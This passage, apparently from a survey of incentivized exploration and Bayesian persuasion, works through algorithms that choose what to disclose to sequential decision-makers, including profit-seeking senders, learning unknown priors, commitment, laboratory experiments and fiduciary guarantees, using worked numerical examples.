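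Partial forgetting gives intermediate results. Suppose one person remembers which actions they took but not the rewards. They always know whether they have tried action 2, so when the algorithm first recommends it, they can tell that the recommendation is a test and not a response to an earlier success. The algorithm can therefore achieve a probability of at most 0.8, the same as when everyone can see all earlier choices.

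Iyer, Xu and Zu (2023), in *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs*, study how knowledge of the past affects persuasion in general. A sender advises a stream of short-sighted people about a situation that their actions change, such as the number of free drivers in a district. Each person knows the full history except the latest ℓ rounds. The sender's best payoff is lowest when people know the full history, never falls as ℓ grows, and is highest when they know none of it. The paper also gives conditions under which the lowest and highest payoffs are equal, so knowledge of the past does not always hurt the sender.

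In the running example, hiding the last two rounds is enough to guarantee testing, because the second and third people then know nothing about earlier rewards. But people usually forget the oldest rounds first, which is less useful to the algorithm here because a person who has just taken action 1 knows its reward.

### An algorithm with its own source of news

A returning person catches up with the algorithm only because both learn from the same choices. If the algorithm has another source of information, it can stay ahead indefinitely. Models of dynamic persuasion cover this situation. The sender in these models often has its own aims, which the next section discusses, but the mechanics apply to any sender.

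The best-known example is in *Beeps* (Ely, 2017). A person works at a computer and stops to check for email once they think the probability that one has arrived is at least p*. The sender can see the inbox and wants the person to work for as long as possible. Emails arrive at random at a known average rate, and the sender chooses when the computer beeps.

Suppose emails arrive once an hour on average and p* is 50%. The formulas in Ely's appendix then give these average working times:

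| When the computer beeps | Average time before the person checks |
|---|---|
| Never | 42 minutes |
| As soon as an email arrives | 60 minutes |
| For a random 79% of emails, at once | 70 minutes |
| 42 minutes after an email arrives | 102 minutes |

The last policy is optimal. No beep can sound in the first 42 minutes, while the person's estimate of the chance that an email has arrived climbs to 50%. After that, as long as they hear no beep, they know that no email had arrived by 42 minutes ago. The chance that one has arrived since then stays at exactly 50%, so they keep working until the beep. Remembering every beep and every silence does not weaken the policy, because the person learns nothing about the inbox from working.

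In *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014) consider an adviser who earns a fee whenever an investor invests. The adviser observes changing market conditions, which the investor learns about only through the adviser. Disclosing information raises the chance of a fee today but reduces the adviser's informational advantage tomorrow.

The greedy policy is a simple rule for this trade-off. It maximises the chance of investment in the current round while revealing as little as possible. If the investor would invest anyway, the adviser says nothing. Suppose investing gains 1 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones, and conditions are good at first with probability 0.3. In each later round, conditions have a one-in-five chance of being redrawn with the same odds.

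In the first round, as in the prosecutor's problem, the adviser always recommends investing when conditions are good and does so three-sevenths of the time when they are bad, so the investor invests with probability 0.6. After that recommendation, the investor starts the next round believing that conditions are good with probability 0.46, and the adviser can get them to invest with probability 0.92. After advice not to invest, those probabilities are 0.06 and 0.12. In the long run, the investor still invests 60% of the time, compared with 30% if the adviser disclosed everything.

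Renault and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal whenever there are only two possible conditions. With more than two, it is often optimal, but they give a counterexample. Their investor acts on current beliefs alone, so the results also apply to a series of short-lived investors who see the earlier messages.

Waiting can be better when the sender's own information is still improving. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Persuading while Learning*, give an example with a product that is good or bad with equal probability. People adopt it if they think it at least 72% likely to be good. The sender gets one signal in round 1 that is right three-quarters of the time, and another in round 2 that is right four-fifths of the time. The best policy depends on how much adoption in round 2 is worth compared with adoption in round 1:

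- Below about 0.62, the sender should persuade as hard as it can in round 1, which brings adoption in that round with probability 0.53.
- Between about 0.62 and 0.955, it should hold back and aim for 0.43.
- Above that, it should say nothing until round 2.

Arieli and colleagues model the audience as a sequence of short-lived people who see all earlier disclosures, and note that a single long-lived person would behave the same way. This equivalence depends on news arriving regardless of what people do. In their main example, a government learns how well a vaccine works, and they acknowledge that the number of people vaccinated would affect what it learns. Their model omits this effect, which is what creates the exploration problem.

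### When the person plans around the advice

The investor and the email checker make each decision without considering later ones. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) compares such short-sighted people with far-sighted ones in a model where each action affects what the person can do next. In every round, the algorithm observes new information that the person lacks.

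In the paper's example, the person starts by taking one of two gambles or declining both. One gamble gains 1 and the other loses 1. Each is equally likely to be the winning one, and the algorithm knows which it is. Either gamble takes the person to a second place, where they can continue to the destination the algorithm prefers or turn back to the start.

If the person is short-sighted, the algorithm should reveal the winning gamble. The person takes it, moves on and reaches the destination, and the algorithm's payoff is 6. A far-sighted person realises that they can get another good tip at the start and keeps returning there for more, which cuts the algorithm's payoff to 4/3.

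Gan and colleagues offer two remedies. The algorithm can make its tips worse, for example by naming the winner 10% of the time and picking at random otherwise, so that they are good enough to get the person to gamble but not worth going back for. Or it can give perfect tips and threaten to stop advising for good if the person turns back. The second remedy earns the algorithm more in this example.

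The best policy is also harder to find for a far-sighted person. Even approximating it is NP-hard, whereas a computer can find the best policy for a short-sighted person in polynomial time. The problem becomes tractable again for people who plan ahead but do not count on receiving more advice, and the threat makes far-sighted people behave in the same way.

The hardness result covers policies whose messages depend only on the current situation, not on what happened before. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (2023) argues that these are the wrong policies for far-sighted people. For example, the algorithm cannot carry out its threat to stop advising without remembering whether the person turned back. It must also carry out the threat even when doing so hurts both sides. An algorithm that needs to explore would lose its influence over the person it stopped advising, and might also lose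 its only source of data.

### Forecasts instead of a shared prior

When the same person returns each round, repetition can replace the assumption that both sides start from the same prior. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, use the example of a drug company that designs a trial for each new drug and a regulator who approves or rejects it. The company wants approvals, while the regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones. After each decision, both learn whether the drug was good. The sequence of drugs can be arbitrary.

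The company replaces the prior with calibrated forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, a third of the drugs given a one-third chance of being good turn out to be good. Methods exist for producing such forecasts for any sequence, even one an opponent has chosen.

Suppose 900 drugs are each forecast to have a one-third chance of being good, and 300 of them are. The company designs trials that favour approval for all 300 good drugs and for half of the 600 bad ones. Half of the drugs with a favourable result are good, so the regulator gains nothing by rejecting them. The company gets 600 approvals, twice as many as it would with perfectly accurate trials. Neither side needs any prior belief about the drugs.

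The regulator is not short-sighted, so the company must also avoid giving the regulator a reason to manipulate it. The company's trials therefore depend on the history of drug quality but never on the regulator's past decisions, so the regulator cannot get a better trial tomorrow by rejecting a drug today.

Camara and colleagues also assume that the regulator makes full and consistent use of any extra information it has, whichever trials the company runs. Under these and some further conditions, the company's average payoff approaches what it would have got from the best fixed trial, given how the regulator would have responded to that trial.

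*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) addresses two weaknesses of these results. One is that full calibration takes time and data that grow exponentially with the number of possible states. Collina and colleagues show that the forecasts need to be unbiased only within each group of rounds that lead to the same policy and the same expected response. With ten policies and ten responses, there are at most 100 such groups, however many states there are. The regret bound then grows only linearly with the number of states.

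The other weakness is in how ties are handled. When exactly half the drugs with a favourable result are good, the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting them, and a slight error in the forecasts could lead the regulator to reject everything. Camara and colleagues excluded this by assuming that the two sides' interests are closely aligned in such cases. Collina and colleagues avoid the assumption for persuasion about two possible states by choosing policies that leave a margin. If the company's trials gave a favourable result for only 45% of the bad drugs, about 53% of the drugs with a favourable result would be good, and the company would still get 570 approvals. They also show that some games with more states have no such policy.

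Ramalingam and colleagues point out that this work avoids the conflict between a long-lived algorithm and short-sighted people that is central to incentivized exploration. The regulator and the company also find out whether a drug was good even if the regulator rejected it. If they learned only about approved drugs, somebody would have to approve doubtful ones to keep the forecasts calibrated, and the exploration problem would return.

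### Long-lived people and exploration

These results do not cover the case where a patient person returns, the algorithm learns only from people's choices, and it can influence them only by choosing what to disclose. In the March 2026 revision of their paper, Immorlica and colleagues describe long-lived people who maximise their long-term reward as a natural extension of incentivized exploration. They state that nobody has studied it, even in the standard version with a shared prior and incentive-compatible recommendations.

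The closest papers each differ from this problem in one way. In Shi and colleagues' model, people stay for many rounds and the system learns from their choices, but it influences them with payments. In Banihashem and colleagues' model, people choose several times, but everyone sees the full record. In Chen and Liu (2026), a forward-looking person experiments with a risky project while another party discloses information about it. That party knows the project's quality from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the experiments. Whether it should disclose gradually or all at once depends on how much it dislikes uncertainty about when the person will stop.

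The running example suggests that a theory of returning people would have to treat memory and patience separately, because memory takes away the algorithm's means of persuasion and patience reduces the need for it. A single patient person needs no persuading, and three forgetful or unacquainted people are easy to persuade. The hard cases involve a few people who return often, remember what they learned, and care somewhat about their own future but not about each other's.

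## When the algorithm wants something other than the person's good

So far, the algorithm's goal has been high total reward for everyone, and it had to persuade people only because each person would rather leave the testing to others. Many platforms also profit from particular choices. A video site benefits when people watch more, and a shop earns a margin on what it sells. This gives people another reason to distrust advice, and they still follow it only if it is incentive-compatible.

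### A commission in the running example

Suppose the algorithm's only objective is to earn a commission of 1 whenever somebody takes action 2 in the running example. If it always recommended action 2, its recommendations would give people no information, so they would take action 1.

Once the algorithm knows both rewards, it can earn much more. Action 2 yields 1 with probability 0.4. When it does, people gain 1 − r by taking it, where r is action 1's reward, so their expected gain is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The algorithm can offset that gain by also recommending action 2 in some cases where it yields 0. A person who complies in those cases loses r, so the algorithm starts with the lowest values of r. If it does this for all values of r up to c, the expected loss is 0.6 × c²/2, which reaches 0.2 when c is about 0.82. People then take action 2 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.82, or about 0.89.

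No incentive-compatible policy can earn more per person, so the benchmark is 0.89, not the 1 that the algorithm would like. People expect a reward of 0.5, exactly what they would get without advice, while an algorithm working for them would give them 0.7. (The next section considers whether such persuasion is fair.)

Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues (2016) prove in *Bayesian Exploration* that an algorithm can approach this kind of benchmark whatever its objective, even one that rewards it when people do badly. They call an action explorable if some incentive-compatible policy recommends it with positive probability in some round. Their policy tries every explorable action. It works in stages, because the results of one action may make it possible to persuade people to try another. When no further action can be added, the policy computes which recommendations give the algorithm the highest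 reward. Exploring makes sense even when the objective is selfish, because extra information never reduces the reward the algorithm can obtain.

When rewards are fixed, the total shortfall from the benchmark is at most a constant, however many people arrive. In the running example, the first person takes action 1, which costs the algorithm 0.89. The second takes action 2 with probability 0.8, as under the threshold policy. The third can take it with probability 0.85 while the algorithm finishes testing. From the fourth person on, the algorithm earns the full 0.89. The total shortfall is about 1.02 commissions.

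When rewards are random, the shortfall grows as log T, which is essentially the best possible rate. The benchmark in this case is slightly weaker because it includes only policies whose recommendations beat every alternative by a small fixed margin.

Mansour and colleagues also let several people act in each round and affect one another, like drivers who share a road. A person acting alone always expects at least the reward of the action that looked best at the start, since they could ignore the advice and take that action. People in a group lose this protection because each compares obeying with disobeying while everyone else obeys, and the advice given to others can make disobeying less attractive. The algorithm may then leave people worse off on average than they would be in the worst equilibrium without it.

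### Selling to more people than the product suits

Much of the work on misaligned aims replaces the exploration problem with a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose a product suits 30% of people. A new person arrives each round, and the algorithm can detect whether the product suits them, but they cannot. They buy if they think there is at least a 50% chance that it suits them. The algorithm's goal is to maximize sales.

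This is the prosecutor's problem with the same numbers. The policy that maximizes sales recommends the product to everyone it suits and to three in seven of the others. As a result, 60% of people buy it, compared with 30% under honest advice.

The fraction of three in seven depends on knowing that the product suits 30% of people. Suppose the algorithm knows only that the share lies between 25% and 35%. If it recommends the product to a fraction x of the people it does not suit, people comply when

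p ≥ (1 − p) · x,

where p is the true share. To be safe over the whole range, the algorithm must choose x for the lowest possible share, which gives 0.25/0.75, or one in three. If the true share is 30%, sales are then 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 53%.

The algorithm could assume the true share is in the middle of the range and keep x at three in seven. But if the true share were 25%, only 44% of the people who received a recommendation would like the product, so nobody would buy. Avoiding this risk lowers sales by about seven percentage points in this example.

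### Learning the share while selling

Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, study an algorithm that starts without knowing the prior and narrows the range as it goes. In the sales example, their method, called Rai (for "robustness against ignorance"), does the following in each round:

1. It estimates the share from the people who have arrived so far.
2. It keeps a set of candidate shares around that estimate. The width of the set shrinks roughly as √(log T / t) after t people.
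3. It considers only policies that would persuade people under every candidate, and picks the one with the highest expected sales under its estimate.

If the lowest candidate lies ε below the true share of 0.3, the algorithm loses ε/(0.7 + ε) sales per person, which is roughly proportional to ε. Since ε is about √(log T / t) in round t, the regret over all T rounds is about √(T log T) lost sales, measured against the 60% sales rate that a known prior would allow.

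The method persuades people in every round with probability at least 1 − 1/√T, or 99.9% for a million people. With the width that the theorem specifies, it would lose about 33,000 of the 600,000 possible sales, compared with only about 5,000 with a margin of four standard errors. The theorem's bound on regret is much looser, at about 62 million for this example, so it has no practical use at this scale.

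Zu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than √T in general. In the sales example, even after a million people, the algorithm cannot reliably distinguish a share of 30% from one about 1/√T lower. Its advice must work in both cases, so the algorithm loses about 1/√T of a sale per person, or √T in total.

The proof uses a more delicate problem with three possible states and five actions, in which the algorithm would succeed every time if the prior were known. The limit remains even if some recommendations are allowed to be unpersuasive. In that case, either the expected number of unpersuasive recommendations or the regret from the other rounds must be at least about √T.

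In the model behind these results, unlike in incentivized exploration, the prior is unknown but the algorithm sees whether the product suits each person before giving advice. It learns the same amount whether or not the person buys, so it never needs anyone to experiment.

### Learning from refusals

Zu and colleagues assume that people do not know the share either, so their purchases reveal nothing about it. Regret can be far lower when people do know it. Li and Lin (2024), in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, give the example of a dating platform that has just opened in Boston. Local users know from experience how often they get on with the people they meet, and the platform can learn this from how they respond to its suggestions.

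In the sales example, each response to a recommendation shows whether the share is above or below x/(1 + x), so the algorithm can search for the share by repeatedly halving the range. Li and Lin prove that the best possible regret grows only as log T in general, and as log log T when people have just two actions, such as buying and not buying. The algorithm does not need to see whether the product suits each person, as long as someone else sends the messages according to its rule.

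Halving the range is wasteful with two actions because one kind of error is much worse than the other. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to exploit this difference when the prior is known but people give the advice too little weight, so that their beliefs move only a fraction α of the way from the prior to the correct posterior.

If α is 0.8, people in the sales example buy only when the correct probability is at least 55%, because 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5. The algorithm can sell to at most 0.3/0.55, or about 54.5%, of people. It would sell to 52.9% if its estimate of α were 0.75, and to nobody if its estimate were 0.85.

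The algorithm therefore starts with a cautious guess and raises it in steps of 1/2 until somebody refuses. After each refusal, it returns to the last guess that worked and squares the step size, to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. Later phases may need many more steps, but each successful step loses correspondingly less, so the loss per phase stays bounded. For a million people, six phases are enough, with at most one refusal in each. Pan and colleagues prove that the resulting log log T regret is the best possible rate, and they extend the method to any finite number of actions.

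Both methods rely on people responding short-sightedly. A returning customer might deliberately refuse now to get more informative advice later. In *Learning to Design Information*, Li and Lin (2025) counter this by delaying the effect of each response on future advice, and achieve a regret of log² T.

### When each choice changes the next person's situation

A sale can also affect what the algorithm can offer the next person. Suppose a shop expects two customers but has only one item left, which suits each customer with probability 0.3. Selling it to the first customer earns 1, while selling it to the second earns 2.

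The algorithm can plan backwards from the second customer. If the item is still unsold by then, the best advice sells it with probability 0.6, which earns 1.2 on average. Selling it to the first customer earns only 1, so the algorithm should say nothing to that customer, who will then not buy. If it persuaded both customers as hard as it could, it would earn 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.08 on average.

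Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, call such problems Markov persuasion processes. The process runs in episodes of H steps, and each step goes as follows:

1. A new, short-sighted person arrives. Everyone can see the current situation, such as the number of items in stock.
2. The algorithm announces its policy, then privately observes something that matters to the person, such as whether the item suits them.
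3. It recommends an action, and the person chooses.
4. The next situation depends on the current one, the private observation and the person's action.

"Markov" means that the current situation contains everything from the past that affects what can happen next. Given the whole model, the algorithm can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step and solving a linear program for each situation.

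Without that knowledge, the algorithm must learn the priors, how situations change, and its own payoffs over T episodes. Wu and colleagues' algorithm is optimistic about its own payoff from choices it has rarely seen, so it steers people towards them and learns. It is pessimistic about the priors and, like Rai, uses only advice that would persuade people under every prior still plausible. Regret grows as √T, and with high probability every recommendation is persuasive.

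This is a form of exploration through persuasion, since the algorithm learns about an action's consequences only when somebody takes it. But the algorithm can persuade people because it privately observes something new at each step, so it does not need to accumulate information first.

The bound holds only if each action is strictly best for the person, by a margin D, with probability at least p₀. In an example with ten situations, ten steps, two actions and a product that suits 30% of people, setting D to 0.5 and p₀ to 0.3 means the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 280 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

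### Regret on both sides

The method also requires the algorithm to know what people want. Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues (2024) object in *Markov Persuasion Processes* that a streaming platform does not know its users' private tastes. In their version, the algorithm starts without knowing the priors, how situations change, or either side's rewards.

No algorithm in this position can keep its regret sublinear and still be reliably persuasive in every episode. Bacchiocchi and colleagues therefore measure both the algorithm's regret and the total reward that people lose by following its advice instead of choosing what is best for them given that advice. They assume people follow the advice anyway, reasoning that people do not know their rewards either and that their average loss shrinks to zero.

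If the algorithm learns after each episode what rewards every available action would have given both sides, both losses grow as √T. If it learns only the rewards from the chosen actions, it has to trade one loss against the other. Suppose the algorithm profits only from action 1 and does not know whether people would be better off with action 2. To find out, it must recommend action 2 to some people and forgo its profit from them. If it does this about T^α times, its estimate is off by about T^(−α/2). Each of the remaining people may lose that much by taking action 1, for a total of about T^(1 − α/2).

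Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, had found a similar trade-off in a different model. Each round, a person makes a series of choices with chance events in between, and plans ahead within the round. The algorithm observes these events as they happen but is not given their probabilities. In the sales example, an algorithm without the probabilities can always fall back on telling the truth, but here it can't, because the best choice now may depend on events that have not happened yet. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee, even with high probability, that its advice will be persuasive in every round.

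The table shows the leading terms of both trade-offs for T = 1,000,000 when the algorithm sees only what actually happened. It omits constants and logarithms.

| α | Algorithm's regret in both models | People's loss, Bacchiocchi and colleagues | People's loss, Bernasconi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 63,100 | 4,000 | 63,100 |

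The algorithm's designer chooses α, which determines how much of the loss from learning falls on people. The last column rises again because Bernasconi and colleagues' algorithm ignores people's interests during its exploration phase, so people lose more when that phase is longer. Bacchiocchi and colleagues avoid this by exploring only with advice that could still be persuasive given the evidence so far. They prove that their trade-off is the best possible for every α from 1/2 to 1.

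### Buyers who also read reviews

People may also have their own information, as in the earlier section on private information. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a platform whose customers also check an outside review site. The platform sees whether a product is good and whether each customer buys, but not what the customer read there.

Suppose that in the sales example, 80% of the people the product suits and 40% of the people it doesn't suit see a good review, and the rest see a bad one. Someone who sees a good review will buy if the chance that the product suits them, based on the algorithm's message alone, is at least one third. Someone who sees a bad review will buy only if that chance is at least three quarters.

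The old policy, which raises the chance that a recommended product suits the person to one half, now persuades only people who have seen good reviews, and sales fall from 60% to 36%. The best policy recommends the product to more people, although each recommendation is weaker evidence that it suits them. Everyone it suits gets a recommendation, as do six in seven of the others, for a total of 90% of people. Just over half of those people have seen good reviews and buy, so sales reach 48%.

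The algorithm can learn how the reviews work by varying the strength of its message. Among people the product suits, the share who buy jumps from 0 to 80% when the strength reaches one third, and to 100% at three quarters. Among the others, it jumps to 40% and then to 100% at the same points. The position of each jump shows how strong the message must be for one kind of review to change a decision, and the jump's height shows how common that review is in that group.

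Vurankaya and Topcu search for the jumps first, then use one policy for everyone else. Regret grows as T^(3/4), where T is the number of people, or about 32,000 for a million people, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result covers only two actions and a source of reviews that never changes. The number of people needed for the search is polynomial in the number of states and possible reviews, but computing the final policy takes exponential time.

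### What each algorithm must see and know

The methods differ most in what they take for granted. "Payoffs" in the table means both sides' payoffs unless it says otherwise.

| Source | What the algorithm observes | What it must know | Does persuasion hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansour and colleagues | actions and their rewards | the prior and how payoffs depend on the state | exactly |
| Zu and colleagues | the state in every round | payoffs | exactly, with high probability |
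| Li and Lin | messages and people's choices | payoffs | except during some tests |
| Pan and colleagues | the state and people's choices | the prior and payoffs | except during some tests |
| Wu and colleagues | the situation, its private observation, people's choices and its own payoff | people's payoffs | exactly, with high probability |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | all chance events, or only those that the person reaches | payoffs and the order of choices and events | approximately |
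| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | situations, private observations, and both sides' rewards from all actions or only the chosen ones | only the possible situations, observations and actions | approximately |
| Vurankaya and Topcu | the state and people's choices | the prior, payoffs, the number of possible private signals, and a minimum margin separating people's responses | approximately, since it must estimate how people will respond |

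## Whether people would comply, and who bears the cost

Whatever the algorithm's aim, most of the policies described so far depend on people knowing the disclosure policy, believing that the algorithm will follow it, and reasoning by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the second person in the running example is told "take action 2" but does not know the policy. If they suspect that everyone gets this advice, they refuse. If they assume that the algorithm gives it only when action 1's reward, r, is below 0.4, they expect 0.2 from action 1 and comply. The algorithm could then send them to action 2 even when r is 0.95. So the advice has no predictable effect on someone who doesn't know the policy, and a person who complies may be acting on a false belief.

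Immorlica and colleagues point out that people must either trust that following the advice is in their interest or check for themselves. Checking usually requires detailed knowledge of the algorithm and sophisticated reasoning. People may also dislike the thought that the algorithm has singled them out to explore.

### Why an algorithm that could cheat would not be believed

Even an algorithm designed only to maximize people's total reward can raise that total by breaking its promise. Under the threshold policy, it should send the second person to action 2 only if r is at most 0.8. Suppose r is 0.9. If the algorithm follows the policy, the second person gets 0.9 and the third tests action 2, which yields 0.4 on average, for an expected total of 1.3. If it secretly sends the second person to test action 2 instead, that person gets 0.4 on average. The third can then take the better action,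 which yields 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94 on average, for an expected total of 1.34. Breaking the promise raises the expected total by 0.4 × (1 − r), which is positive for every r below 1.

A second person who understands this will expect to hear "take action 2" at almost any value of r. The advice then tells them almost nothing, and they take action 1. The next person reasons in the same way. With n people still to come, the algorithm gains from a test whenever

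r − 0.4 < 0.4 · n · (1 − r).

For n = 5, this means whenever r is below 0.8, which makes the advice selective enough to believe. For any larger n, the advice is not selective enough, so in a line of a thousand people, nobody would test action 2 before the 995th. The total regret would be about 199, which is almost as bad as telling people nothing (200) and much worse than full disclosure (72).

Partial trust is enough for some exploration. Suppose people think the algorithm keeps to its threshold with probability ρ and otherwise recommends action 2 regardless of r. If ρ is 0.8, the highest threshold the second person will accept falls from 0.8 to 0.73. If ρ is below 5/9, the second person won't accept any threshold.

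Other arrangements can sometimes replace a binding promise. Best and Quigley found that a public record of past accuracy can help. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who privately runs experiments and then chooses which results to reveal, along with the design of the experiments behind them. It identifies a condition under which the sender does as well in its best equilibrium as it would with full commitment. However, that sender can run experiments without anyone's cooperation, while an exploring algorithm gets its data only from the people it is trying to persuade.

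### Persuasion in the laboratory

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports an experiment on commitment that uses a game much like the prosecutor's problem. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red. Before the draw, the sender publicly chooses a rule for turning the colour into a message. With probability ρ, the message follows this rule. Otherwise, it follows a revised rule, hidden from the receiver, that the sender chooses after seeing the ball.

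With full commitment, the sender does best to report every red ball and half of the blue balls as red. If ρ is below one half, theory predicts that the messages will convey nothing. These predictions are for senders who can lie. In other sessions, senders could only tell the truth or send an uninformative message. Theory predicts full revelation there at low ρ, because receivers should treat an uninformative message as bad news.

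Fréchette and colleagues ran 24 sessions with 384 New York University students. Each student played 25 paid rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten. The table shows how strongly the ball's colour would correlate with a Bayesian receiver's guess, given the rules senders chose.

| Probability that the announced rule applies | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders can only conceal: predicted | Senders can only conceal: observed |
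|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Receivers understood the point of commitment. When ρ was 20%, they largely ignored how informative the announced rule was, and when it was 100%, they guessed red more often after stronger evidence. But they were not Bayesian. Most seemed to have a threshold for guessing red, which differed from person to person. A sender who could lie did best against such receivers by reporting about 63% of blue balls honestly instead of 50%.

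Many senders did not use their power to commit. When ρ was 80% and lying was possible, about 30% of the observed strategies amounted to saying "red" whatever the colour, even in the announced rule. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness. For a platform, the receivers' behaviour matters more, because its designers can compute the best policy. But unlike a platform's users, the receivers saw the exact rule, knew a computer enforced it, and got complete feedback after every round. The experiment therefore tested whether people respond to commitment, but not whether they would believe a company that promised it.

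Tang and Ho (*On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, 2021) tested people's reasoning separately from their trust. They paid 400 online workers to guess which of two urns a ball came from. The workers knew how likely each urn was and what it contained. One group started with a 40% chance of urn X and the other with 20%, but the urns' contents gave both groups the same set of posterior probabilities after a red ball.

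The share of workers choosing urn X rose gradually with its probability, whereas Bayesian workers would have switched to X as soon as that probability passed 50%. The share also differed between the two groups even when the posteriors were equal. In the 40% group, a sender who wanted people to choose X would have done best to raise its probability to between 60% and 70%. The bonus for a correct guess was only three cents, and Tang and Ho's model allows for some workers guessing at random, so part of the gradual rise may reflect inattention.

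These results count against policies that leave people exactly indifferent, as the threshold policy does with the second person. But a safety margin can add little regret. Suppose people in the running example take action 2 only if they expect it to be better by at least 0.05. Lowering the second person's threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 satisfies this condition, and the third person still has enough reason to do the remaining tests. Total regret rises from 0.508 to about 0.518.

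### Learning from other people's choices

The policies that show people past outcomes rely on simpler reasoning. Immorlica and colleagues assume that people roughly follow observed averages, and they cite experiments by Chandrasekhar and colleagues and by Dasaratha and He in which naive averaging predicted behaviour well in some situations. These results support the assumption, but the experiments studied how people combine information, not whether they explore.

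Other experiments show that people are not always short-sighted. Chernulich, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) let people choose between a constant payoff and entering a market where the payoff was risky and changed over time. More people entered when only entrants could see the risky payoff, which suggests that they valued the information. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) studied people who could learn from each other. They found behaviour consistent with free-riding, where some people leave the testing to others, along with "lonely pioneers" and frequent switching that the theory did not predict. In both experiments, the people who explored could use what they learned, unlike someone who chooses once and leaves.

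No laboratory experiment or field trial appears to have tested incentivized exploration, in which people choose in turn and an algorithm learns only from their choices. The closest is probably *For the 'Greater Good'* (Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol, 2024), an online experiment with 2,600 people in groups of four. Each group had to split between two options with two places each. Everyone knew their own payoff from one option but only the possible payoffs from the other. In one treatment, a computer with access to all the payoffs recommended whichever option would maximise the group's total, and people knew this.

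About 71.5% of people followed the recommendation. When following it was against their own interest, 38.0% still did so, largely because they misunderstood the policy. Even when individual and group interests agreed, too few people complied for the recommendations to do better than telling everyone their payoffs.

An algorithm that explores could handle refusals better than this one, because it needs only some people to accept each test and can recommend the test again. But its policy is harder to explain. The third person in the running example must work out what an earlier person might have found, which the people in this experiment did not have to do.

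### Who does the testing

Incentive compatibility protects people only on average. The table compares expected rewards in the running example.

| Person | No advice | Full disclosure | Threshold policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.592 |
| 4 onwards | 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.7 |

Under the threshold policy, nobody expects to do worse than they would without advice. The second and third people do worse than under full disclosure, but everyone after them does better. Someone who did not know their place in a long line would therefore prefer the threshold policy, while someone who knew they were second would prefer full disclosure.

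Hidden exploration shares the burden more evenly, because a random draw decides whether each person explores. Everyone who arrives after the initial samples expects to do slightly better than they would without advice. Focus groups concentrate the burden again on their members, who choose with very little information so that later people can see a large record.

These averages also leave out the information the algorithm has when it gives the advice. If r is 0.7, it sends the second person to an action with an expected reward of 0.4. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) argues that people could naturally see such advice as a betrayal of trust, and that some would be better off ignoring the system and taking their default action, the one that looked best at the start. This is true given the algorithm's information, but the second person doesn't know r, so they can't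 tell whether they are one of those people.

### Guaranteeing each person at least the default

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must use everything they know in their client's interest. Applied strictly, this standard would require the algorithm to recommend whatever the person would choose if they had the same information, so it leads to the same choices as full disclosure. Bahar and colleagues propose two weaker guarantees, both based on what the algorithm knows at the time:

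- Under the ex-post guarantee, it may not recommend any action that it expects to pay less than the default.
- Under the ex-ante guarantee, it may choose the recommendation by lottery, as long as the lottery's average expected reward is at least that of the default.

In their example, three actions have fixed rewards that are equally likely to be any whole number from 0 up to 30, 20 and 10. The means are 15, 10 and 5, so action 1 is the default and the first person takes it. What can happen next depends on its reward:

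- If action 1 pays 4, both guarantees allow the algorithm to test both other actions, even if action 2 turns out to pay 7. A strict fiduciary would then stop at action 2, because 7 is more than action 3's mean of 5.
- If action 1 pays 8, the ex-post guarantee rules out action 3. The ex-ante guarantee allows a lottery that picks action 2 with probability 0.6 and action 3 with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.
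- If action 1 pays more than 10, neither guarantee allows any test. The probability of this is about 65%.

Once the algorithm finds an action that beats the default, it can test more actions. If the default, action 1, has a reward of 8, action 2 has a reward of 9, and the untested action 3 has an expected reward of 5, the algorithm can send each new person to action 3 with probability 1/4 and to action 2 otherwise, because 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8. The order of tests therefore matters, and Bahar and colleagues give a method for finding the best order. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of actions but does not depend on the number of people.

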